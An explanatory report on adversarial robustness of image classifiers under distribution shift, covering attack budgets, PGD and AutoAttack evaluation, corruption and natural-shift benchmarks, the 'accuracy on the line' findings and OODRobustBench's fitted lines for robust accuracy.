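# Adversarial robustness under distribution shift: does robust accuracy stay on the line?

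## What does it mean to attack a model on shifted data?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually judge it by its accuracy on a test set of labelled pictures that come from the same source as the training pictures but weren't used in training. Outside the laboratory, somebody may tamper with a picture to force a wrong label, or the pictures may stop resembling the training pictures because of fog, a cheap camera or an odd viewpoint, or because they are drawings. Research on tampering is called adversarial robustness, and research on unfamiliar pictures is called distribution shift. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. Adversarial robustness under distribution shift is how well a classifier resists tampering with pictures that were already unfamiliar.

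Test images are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they have the same classes but a different source, style or quality. Most of the evidence comes from two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, at far higher resolution.

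### The attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still name it correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of attack-resistant models, defines this formally for an image x with correct label y. A perturbation δ is a list of numbers to add to the pixel values. It succeeds if the classifier's top-scoring class for x + δ is no longer y and δ is small enough. Small enough nearly always means ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget and the double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size.

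Most papers measure the size of an attacker's change with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may therefore change every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole list of changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1. These budgets permit quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ∞ attacker who changes each one by the full 8/255 makes a change of Euclidean length 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attacker can instead use the whole budget on one colour value and move it by half the scale.

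Croce and colleagues take these budgets from earlier work, which set them so that no permitted change should alter the true label of an in-distribution image. It doesn't follow that a change of up to 8/255 would also preserve the true label of an image that has already lost most of its contrast to fog.

### Training against the attack

An attacker who knows the network's weights can find a good perturbation using gradients, as training does. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower a loss L, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise L. The simplest method takes one step, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), which moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and after each one moves any value outside the permitted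 range back to the nearest edge.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part, the attack, is to find the permitted perturbation of a given image that does the most damage. The outer part, the training, is to choose weights that make the average damage, E, as small as possible. Adversarial training attempts to solve both parts in practice by running PGD on each batch of images and training on the perturbed versions instead of the originals. Neither part is guaranteed to be solvable, but Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. This suggested that no gradient-based attack would find much more damaging perturbations than PGD did.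 They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attack than to classify clean images. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against PGD.

The formula averages over the distribution that the training images came from. A model can do very well by this measure and still have no protection against attacks on images from another distribution, because the objective doesn't include them.

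### Why a measured robust accuracy is a ceiling

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly whatever perturbation within the budget an attacker picks. The "whatever" causes trouble. Nobody can check every perturbation, and computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Researchers run an attack and count the images that survive it. But an image that survives one attack may fall to a better one, so the count is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A stronger attack can lower it and nothing can raise it. (Certification methods prove lower bounds, which often fall far short of the truth.)

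Weak attacks misled the field for years. One cause is the scale of a network's output scores. Multiplying them all by a large constant leaves the network's decisions unchanged, because the ranking of the classes stays the same, but it saturates the standard loss. The gradient then rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. An attack using the standard loss reduced its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while an attack using a loss that ignores the scale of the scores reduced it to 41.16%.

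Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one using the standard loss and the other a scale-free loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so it still works where gradients are misleading. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without built-in randomness and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. One defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. Adversarial training held up much better, and a network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

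AutoAttack has since become the standard test, and RobustBench uses it to rank models. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence. RobustBench excludes some kinds of defence, such as randomised ones, because they tend to make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. It also accepts lower robust accuracy figures from anyone who designs a better attack on a particular model.

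### Where the shifted images come from

The simplest way to get shifted data is to corrupt the images in an existing test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs for 15 corruptions: three kinds of noise, four of blur, snow, frost and fog, and digital changes such as lower contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. ImageNet-C applies them to ImageNet, and CIFAR-10-C applies them to CIFAR-10. The images keep their original labels, and the experimenter knows exactly what has changed.

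Natural shifts require new images, and the mildest come from attempts to reproduce the original data distribution. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built CIFAR-10.1 by repeating CIFAR-10's selection procedure on the same source archive, down to the mix of search keywords, to get about 2,000 new images. Standard networks' clean accuracy still fell from about 93% to 85%. They did the same for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), collecting 10,000 new images from Flickr to make ImageNet-V2, and clean accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points.

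Other sets deliberately differ from the original. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, origami figures, tattoos, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects at home, with randomly assigned backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. Classifiers score 40 to 45 points lower in accuracy on the resulting 50,000 photos than on other benchmarks.

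ImageNet-A contains 7,500 ordinary, unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded a large number of photographs and discarded every one that a pair of standard networks could classify. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 survived this filter, and the researchers picked 80 of those by hand. Their paper is titled *Natural Adversarial Examples*, but the images have not been attacked, so this report treats ImageNet-A as another natural shift to which an attack can then be applied.

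### Shift first, then attack

To measure robust accuracy on shifted data, the experimenter first fixes a shifted image x′, for example by adding fog to a test photograph or taking an image from ImageNet-R. The attacker then searches for a perturbation δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that makes the model misclassify x′ + δ. The limit ε applies to the distance from x′, so although heavy fog may change pixel values by far more than 8/255, that change doesn't count toward the limit.

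The shift comes before the attack. If the attack came first, the fog or blur might well spoil its finely tuned perturbation and make the test easier for the model. Shifting first also matches a plausible situation, in which a camera takes a picture in bad weather and someone then edits the file.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the type and size of attack the same as in training, so that only the images change. It also tests unfamiliar attacks on familiar images, which is a threat shift. For each model, the image-shift test takes 80 rounds of attack: one on the ordinary test set, 75 on corrupted versions and four on natural shifts. AutoAttack is too slow for that, so the benchmark uses MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On familiar images, the two attacks' results differ by an average of 0.16 points. On shifted images, the comparison covered only ten models and corruptions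 of middle severity, but the gaps were also small, at a few tenths of a point.

Attacking a model on shifted data is easy to confuse with a much more common test, in which many papers run an adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C and report its accuracy. RobustBench's corruption leaderboard uses the same kind of test. It involves no attacker and measures clean accuracy on OOD images, averaged over the types of corruption, whereas robust accuracy is measured under the worst perturbation of each image. A good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other. CARD-Deck, which topped RobustBench's corruption leaderboard when Li and colleagues tested it, classified 83.5% of shifted CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack but only 0.5% under attack.

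### One model, four numbers

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a large WideResNet-70-16 network on CIFAR-10 using a variant of adversarial training. They supplemented the 50,000 real training images with 50 million synthetic ones from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the synthetic images imitate that dataset's distribution. The network set a record on RobustBench. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains from aligning a classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model.

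Li and colleagues measured the 2023 network both ways, on both kinds of image, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| | Familiar images (ID) | Shifted images (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean accuracy) | 93.2% | 76.0% |
| Attack on every image (robust accuracy) | 70.7% | 44.4% |

A user whose images resemble CIFAR-10 and who faces no attacker can expect 93.2% accuracy, or about one mistake in fifteen. If the images change and there is still no attacker, 76.0% is a fair estimate, so about one label in four is wrong. The 70.7% shown on a robustness leaderboard is an upper bound on accuracy under attack when the images still resemble the training set. When the images change and there is also an attacker, the upper bound is 44.4%, so the attacker can cause a wrong label on more than half of the images.

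Both OOD figures are averages that give half the weight to corruptions and half to natural shifts. With 15 corruptions and four natural sets, each corruption counts for a thirtieth of the total and each natural set for an eighth. A set of shrunken ImageNet-R pictures therefore counts almost four times as much as fog. For a user who expects only fog, the fog result is more useful than either average.

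The user can't work out the 44.4% robust accuracy on shifted images from the other three figures by simple proportion either. On familiar images, about 76% of the model's correct answers survive the attack (70.7 out of 93.2). If the same share survived on shifted images, robust accuracy there would be about 58%. The measured value is 13 points lower, so the shift has also made the model's correct answers easier to overturn.

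Published results rarely include figures like the 44.4%. Leaderboards such as RobustBench report robust accuracy on familiar images, so anyone who uses them to choose a model is assuming that the ranking, and perhaps some of the margin, will hold on shifted images. Testing one network can't show whether that assumption is sound. Li and colleagues ran 706 models through their benchmark, enough to test whether robust accuracy on familiar images predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones across many models.

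## What is the line for models that are not under attack?

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's clean accuracy on an OOD test set against its clean accuracy on an ID test set. For most of the dataset pairs they tried, the points lie very close to a straight line, somewhat below the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal. The models had little in common apart from their training data. They included convolutional networks of many designs, nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and logistic regression on raw pixels, and the old methods fall on the same line as the new ones.

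| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (new images, same selection procedure) | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, images from ImageNet) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW (land use in satellite images) | Later years, worst-scoring region | 0.984 | 162 |
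| YCB-Objects (position of a rendered object) | Unfamiliar background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam (animals in camera traps), networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

R² is the share of the variation in OOD performance between models that the fitted line accounts for, so a value of 0.995 means the line accounts for almost all of it. The iWildCam figures are lower partly because the measurements are noisy, as many of the dataset's 182 species appear in ten or fewer test pictures.

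Miller and colleagues then tried to move models off the line. They varied network depth, learning rate and regularisation, tested a network after each of its 350 passes through the training data, and trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10 as small as 1,000 images. These changes only moved models along the same line (R² stayed at 0.99). So if a network trained on a tenth of the data and a larger one stopped halfway through training do equally well on CIFAR-10, they will also do about equally well on CIFAR-10.2, a second reproduction of CIFAR-10. Earlier studies had found much the same for methods meant to improve robustness. Adversarial training, data augmentation and several others gave no gain over ordinary training on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet or FMoW beyond what would be expected from ID accuracy.

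Existing theory gave no reason to expect this. The standard bounds limit the difference between ID and OOD accuracy by some measure of distance between the two distributions. Under these bounds, OOD accuracy can lie anywhere in a band around the diagonal, so it is predictable only when the band is so narrow that the two accuracies nearly coincide. In the experiments, OOD accuracy is predictable even though it is clearly lower than ID accuracy.

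### The probit scale

The line is straightest when accuracies are put through the probit transform. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The probit transform is the inverse, Φ⁻¹, which turns an accuracy into a z value. An accuracy of 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33, a distance of 1.04, while the nine points from 50% to 59% cover only 0.23. The transform thus stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

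Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a straight line on the ordinary scale must stop somewhere, whereas probit values have no limit. The gain in fit is modest. For ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2, R² is 0.98 on the ordinary scale and rounds to 1.0 on the probit scale. The choice matters more when the models range from very poor to very good. (The logit scale, which stretches the ends in a similar way, does about as well.)

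The fitted relationship is

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset

Two points give an illustrative line on the probit scale for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. One is random guessing among ten classes, which gives 10% accuracy on both sets. The other is the 93% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-10.1 that Recht and colleagues reported for standard networks. The line has a slope of 0.84 and an offset of −0.20, which gives 91.6% OOD accuracy at 97% ID accuracy. Along this line, raising ID accuracy by 4 percentage points, from 93% to 97%, raises OOD accuracy by 6.6 points. OOD accuracy can therefore catch up in percentage points even when the slope on the probit scale is below 1.

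### Effective robustness

If better ID accuracy brings better OOD accuracy anyway, a new training method that raises both has not necessarily done anything about distribution shift in particular. Taori and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed measuring what is left over. Write β(a) for the OOD accuracy that the line gives for a model with ID accuracy a. Then

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

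Suppose model A scores 90% ID and 84% OOD. The illustrative line above predicts 80.9% OOD, so model A's effective robustness is +3.1 points. Model B scores 97% ID and 91% OOD, against a predicted 91.6%, so its effective robustness is −0.6 points. Model B is still more accurate on both ID and OOD images. Effective robustness is for judging methods, and someone choosing a model to use should look at OOD accuracy.

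Miller and colleagues point out that a classifier can also rise above the line by sometimes ignoring the image and guessing. If the network with 93% ID and 85% OOD accuracy guesses on half of all images, its accuracy falls to 51.5% ID and 47.5% OOD. The line predicts about 43% OOD at that ID accuracy, so the network gains more than four points of effective robustness despite being much less accurate on both distributions. This happens because the line is curved when plotted in ordinary accuracy, while mixing in guesses moves a model along a straight path that lies above the curve.

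Pretraining on other data is a more useful way to move a model off the line, but it doesn't always work. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW stay on the usual line for those datasets, but those fine-tuned on iWildCam follow a different line. ImageNet networks that classify CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10 lie above the line.

If larger networks follow the line, they should gain OOD accuracy only through higher ID accuracy. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CNS-Bench*, using an image generator that applies 14 shifts, including snow and a cartoon style, at gradually increasing strength. In the DeiT3 family of vision transformers, larger models were more accurate on shifted images. When the researchers controlled for ID accuracy, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358, and they concluded that the gain comes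 from better ID accuracy rather than the extra parameters. Their table of accuracies fits this conclusion rather poorly. The smallest and largest DeiT3 models both score 92% on the unshifted generated images, but 77% and 81% at the strongest shift. The conclusion may depend heavily on which images are used to measure ID accuracy, and the test covers only one family of five models.

### A Gaussian model that produces a line

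Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which a line must appear. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, equally common. An input x is a list of d numbers and follows a normal distribution centred on y·μ, with the same variance σ² in every direction. The shift changes the centre and the spread:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Here α scales the original signal, γ scales the noise, and the class centres also move by an amount β in a random direction Δ of length 1. This β is a plain number, unrelated to the β(a) above.

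A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θᵀx. Its ID accuracy works out as Φ(θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ)), so the probit of its accuracy is simply its ratio of signal to noise. Doing the same for the shifted data gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θᵀΔ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line through the origin with slope α/γ. The second term depends on the overlap between the classifier's direction and the random direction Δ. It is small because two unrelated directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of 1/√d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the second term is no larger than (β/γσ)·√(2 log(2/δ)/d).

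The paper's simulation of this used 100,000 dimensions and a slope of 0.7. At those settings the second term is typically about 0.05 on the probit scale, so a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should get 81.5% OOD, give or take a little over one point. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

The argument requires θ and Δ to be independent, and training on ID data alone guarantees this. Extra training data that carry information about Δ can raise a model above the line, and an attacker who chooses Δ to exploit θ removes the independence entirely.

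It also needs the noise to keep its shape. Suppose the original noise has covariance Σ, with more variance in some directions than in others, and the shift adds equal noise of variance s² in every direction. The squared ratio of the two probit values, ID over OOD, is then

1 + s²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ)

For a line through the origin, the shift would have to multiply the noise variance by the same factor for every classifier. When the shift adds the same variance in every direction, this happens only if Σ was already equal in all directions. Miller and colleagues simulated a case where it was not. Of 500 coordinates, ten had variance 1/200 and the rest had variance 1/2, and the shift added 1/8 to each. This multiplied the variance of the ten low-variance coordinates by 26 and that of the others by only 1.25. The classifiers that relied most on the low-variance coordinates, which works very well on ID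 data, therefore lost the most accuracy. If the shift instead multiplies the whole of Σ by a constant, the noise variance grows by the same factor for every classifier and the line returns.

This gave a testable prediction about real images. Gaussian noise has one of the weakest trends among the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues replaced it with noise that had the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. That's a good result for such a crude model, but the model can't predict which real shifts will produce a line, as the researchers acknowledge, and other accounts fit the same facts. Recht and colleagues had earlier derived a probit line by assigning each image a hardness and each classifier a skill. Mania and Sra (2020) derived an approximate one from the observation that a weaker model rarely gets right what a stronger model gets wrong.

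### Shifts without a line

In the original study, the linear fit was worst on Camelyon17, with an R² of 0.40. The task is to say whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains tumour. The OOD patches come from a hospital that supplied no training images and that stains and scans its slides differently. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored between 50% (chance for two classes) and 95% on the new hospital's patches.

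Averaging each model over ten training runs left R² at 0.39, so luck in training isn't the cause. Randomly altering the colours of the training images to imitate differences between hospitals raised R² to 0.77, or to 0.95 when combined with averaging. The test set may be part of the cause, because its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides and so resemble one another. Miller and colleagues imitated this by building test sets of 10,000 images from altered copies of a limited number of CIFAR images. The linear trend nearly disappeared with one or two originals per class and returned with hundreds.

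*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) compared ID and OOD accuracy on 172 dataset pairs. It used over 31,000 networks, produced by taking nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet and training them further on new tasks. Only some pairs showed a rising line. On others, the points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal ID accuracy and widely different OOD accuracy, or a flat line with OOD accuracy near zero, where nothing carried over to the new images. On the rest, the points showed no clear pattern.

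So the near-perfect fits in the table come from a favourable selection of shifts, many of which produce data similar to the training data. Wenzel and colleagues still found that ID classification error predicted OOD error better than the other measures available from ID data. They never found a trend of OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose, and concluded that maximising ID accuracy remained a good strategy.

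### When better means worse

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) disputed that conclusion in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. The line could fall if, for example, cows stood on grass in the training photographs and on sand in the test photographs. A classifier that relied on the background would then gain accuracy on the first set and lose it on the second.

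They returned to Camelyon17 with ten copies of one network, each pretrained from a different random start. They retrained only the last layer of each copy, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. In nearly all ten networks, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. They trained another 24,000 models with a method that forces models to rely on different features. These models covered a wider range of accuracies, and OOD accuracy clearly fell as ID accuracy rose, except at lower accuracies, where both rose together. There seems to be a best point, after which a model becomes more accurate on the hospitals it was trained on and less accurate on others.

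Teney and colleagues also showed how a large survey might miss this. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared, leaving Wenzel and colleagues' vertical line. The researchers also found inverse correlations, to different extents, on four of five other datasets using only well-known training methods. This matters because one could object that the 24,000 varied models are artificial and that the ordinary ones differ very little in ID accuracy. On those four datasets, anyone who stops training at the best ID score may miss the model that does best OOD.

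Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify conditions under which the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy becomes negative. Some training labels must be wrong, the model must memorise them, and the data must contain many nuisance features, which are unrelated to the class. The features that matter point to the correct label, so a classifier fits a mislabelled image by putting weight on nuisance features. These weights may do little harm until a shift changes the nuisance features.

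Their theorem makes this precise for a linear classifier and a shift that leaves the useful features alone. Say the classifier uses k nuisance features, each with a weight between τ and M in size. The shift must on average push against those weights, with strength γ, and the classifier's score on a correctly classified point must not exceed a limit C, itself no larger than kτγ. If the shift has random spread σ, it turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

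Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

With the other quantities fixed, Γ grows with k. More data can then lower OOD accuracy, because at a constant label error rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and the classifier uses more nuisance features to memorise them. In the paper's simulations with label noise, larger datasets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

They also trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW in which region and label were artificially correlated. ID and OOD accuracy were inversely correlated when the label noise probability was 0.5 and training continued until the networks fitted every label. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when the labels were noisy and the networks stopped short of memorising them all. A noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, and in a test on coloured handwritten digits the correlation reversed only at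 the higher noise levels. The results therefore show how the correlation could reverse, but are weaker evidence that it will on reasonably clean datasets.

### Why robust accuracy might not follow

Even a nearly perfect line for clean accuracy guarantees nothing about models under attack. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, including very accurate ones, have 0% to 10% accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255. Miller and colleagues contrast them with an adversarially trained network that has 91% clean accuracy and about 65% robust accuracy, so no single line from clean to robust accuracy could fit both the ordinary networks and this one.

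Clean and robust accuracy often trade off, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Teney and colleagues count this as another inverse correlation, treating attacked images as an extreme kind of shift. On that view, some features that help a model classify clean images mislead it on attacked ones. The trade-off isn't universal. The top three entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2021, all built to resist attack, ranked in the same order on both measures, from 92.2% clean and 66.6% robust accuracy down to 88.5% and 64.6%.

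Two models can thus be at the same point on the clean line but have very different accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues used the models they had collected for RobustBench to analyse how robustness to attack affects performance under distribution shift. Testing whether robust accuracy on shifted images follows robust accuracy on familiar ones requires attacking both sets of images.

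## Does robust accuracy stay on the line, and how large is the discount?

Robust accuracy also follows a line, and when scores are averaged over many shifts, the fit is about as close as the best fits for clean accuracy. The line lies well below the diagonal, so a model that resists attacks on familiar images fails under attack much more often on shifted ones.

Croce and colleagues saw the first sign of this in the models they had collected for RobustBench. They used AutoAttack to test the models on CIFAR-10 and three shifted datasets (CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10), and found a clear positive correlation between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on the shifted datasets. But they had only 39 models, all ResNets or WideResNets, so the correlation might not hold for other architectures. Li and colleagues tested a much larger and more varied collection.

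OODRobustBench argues on its website that the line for clean accuracy gave no reason to expect one for robust accuracy, because the two measures usually trade off against each other. The trade-off does mean that nobody could derive the second line from the first, but it doesn't make a second line unlikely, since each measure could follow its own.

### The models and the test sets

The collection holds 635 CIFAR-10 models, 396 built to resist ℓ∞ attacks and 239 to resist ℓ2 attacks, and 56 ImageNet models built to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The attack budgets are the usual 8/255, 0.5 and 4/255, respectively. Another ten CIFAR-10 models are meant to resist attacks not bounded by an ℓp norm, such as slight warping or recolouring, and five more are meant to handle common corruptions.

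Li and colleagues downloaded 187 of the 706 models, 103 from RobustBench and 84 from other publications. They trained the remaining 519 on CIFAR-10, using 20 convolutional architectures. For the ℓ∞ budget, they trained each architecture 15 times. Eight runs used ordinary PGD adversarial training with different batch sizes, learning rates and weight decays. The other seven used the best of those settings with other training methods, mainly TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under attack.

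Some of the models that Li and colleagues trained themselves were much worse than the public ones. Before fitting lines, they removed every model whose clean and robust accuracy added up to less than 110%. For example, a model with 80% clean and 29% robust accuracy would be removed. This left 557 models.

The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts: the 15 corruptions and eight natural sets. Four of the natural sets are for ImageNet models: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The other four, for CIFAR-10 models, are CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and CIFAR10-R, a new set that Li and colleagues made by shrinking ImageNet-R pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR10-R covers only eight of the ten classes because ImageNet-R has no suitable aeroplanes or horses. The benchmark tests each model on 79 shifted test sets, and the model's overall OOD score gives equal weight to corruptions and natural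 shifts.

Each model also goes through one attack on the ordinary test set and six kinds of unfamiliar attack, which brings the total to 86 rounds per model and about 60,700 across all models.

### A cheaper attack

That many rounds of AutoAttack would have taken too long. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that AutoAttack needed about 65 times as much computing time as a 20-step PGD attack on a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Robust models are especially slow to test, because an image that survives one of AutoAttack's four attacks goes on to the next.

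MM5, which Li and colleagues used instead, is one of the cheaper attacks from the same paper. The letters stand for "minimum margin". A standard PGD attack tries to push down the probability of the correct class, but a classifier makes a mistake only when some other class overtakes the correct one. If an attack cuts the correct class from 60% to 40% and spreads the difference over nine rivals, the label may well stay the same. MM5 picks one wrong class t and minimises the margin

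z_y − z_t

where z_y and z_t are the network's raw output scores for the correct class and for t. Once the margin is negative, the attack has succeeded. With 20 PGD steps per run on CIFAR-10, attacking each wrong class in turn this way had a success rate of 51.4%, against 48.3% for the standard loss.

Trying every wrong class is slow, especially on ImageNet, where each image has 999 of them. MM5 ranks the wrong classes by the network's scores on the unattacked image, tries only the top five, and stops as soon as one succeeds. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues found that it was 99.78% as successful as trying all nine wrong classes and took 56% of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 99.82% as successful and took 5% of the time.

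On familiar images, MM5's results for the public RobustBench models are generally within half a point of AutoAttack's, with two exceptions. For those two, Li and colleagues used a heavier version of the attack, with 100 steps and nine wrong classes, and its results were close to AutoAttack's.

Agreement on shifted images matters more for the line. If MM5 became weaker on corrupted images, robust accuracy there would look too high and the discount too small. Li and colleagues found small gaps there, but they tested only ten models and no natural shifts. Still, MM5 would have to do far worse on other models or shifts to change a discount of around 20 points by much.

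### The fitted lines

For each shift, Li and colleagues plotted every model's OOD robust accuracy against its ID robust accuracy and fitted a straight line. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, R² is above 0.9 on 17 of the 19 shifts, and the two exceptions are both kinds of noise. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models, it is above 0.9 on 16 of the 19. The fit is weaker on ImageNet, where R² reaches 0.90 on ten of the 19. When OOD robust accuracy is averaged over all the shifts, R² is 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96 in the three set-ups. The averages probably fit better because a model's unusually good results on some corruptions offset its unusually bad results on others.

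Most of the models in the CIFAR-10 fits come from one laboratory, and many differ only in a setting such as the learning rate, so one could object that they aren't independent evidence. Li and colleagues also fitted the lines to the public models alone, which use a much wider range of training methods. For the ℓ∞ models, the R² of the overall score fell only to 0.97, so the general trend doesn't depend on the laboratory's own models, although the fits for some individual corruptions became considerably looser.

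The first version of the paper, from 2023, has plots with the slope and intercept of each line:

| Models | Shifts | Slope | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Natural | 0.64 | −6.30 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Corruptions | 0.79 | −4.16 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Natural | 0.43 | −4.79 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Corruptions | 0.55 | −6.75 | 0.93 |

These lines use ordinary percentages, whereas Miller and colleagues used the probit scale for clean accuracy. The choice makes little difference for these models because their ID robust accuracy runs from roughly 20% to 70%, where the probit scale is nearly linear. The midpoint between those two values is 43.7% on the probit scale and 45% on the ordinary scale. The two scales diverge near 100%, but no models have reached that range yet.

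Based on the slopes, a CIFAR-10 model with ten points more ID robust accuracy than another should have about 6.4 points more robust accuracy on natural shifts and 7.9 points more on corruptions. On ImageNet, the same ten-point difference corresponds to only 4.3 points on natural shifts and 5.5 on corruptions.

The intercept is harder to interpret because it is the line's value for a model with no ID robust accuracy, and an accuracy of −6.30% is impossible. It's best read as a fixed amount subtracted after multiplying ID robust accuracy by the slope. A CIFAR-10 model needs nearly 10% ID robust accuracy before the line for natural shifts rises above zero, and about 5% before the line for corruptions does. The relationship must flatten out somewhere near zero, but all the fitted models are well above that range.

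The lines can be tried on the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, which has 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

natural shifts: 0.64 × 70.7 − 6.30 = 38.9%

corruptions: 0.79 × 70.7 − 4.16 = 51.7%

The predicted overall OOD score is the mean of the two, 45.3%, and the measured value is 44.4%. The estimate was 58% when we assumed that the same share of correct answers would remain correct under attack on shifted images as on familiar ones, so the line is a far better guide than simple proportion. For a weaker model, a small PreActResNet-18 with 43.3% ID robust accuracy, the same method predicts 25.7% OOD, and the measured value is 25.3%. Both networks were among the hundreds used to fit the lines, so these are not strictly forecasts, although a single model has very little influence on a line.

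What is left over after the prediction is the robust counterpart of effective robustness:

adversarial effective robustness = OOD robust accuracy − β(ID robust accuracy)

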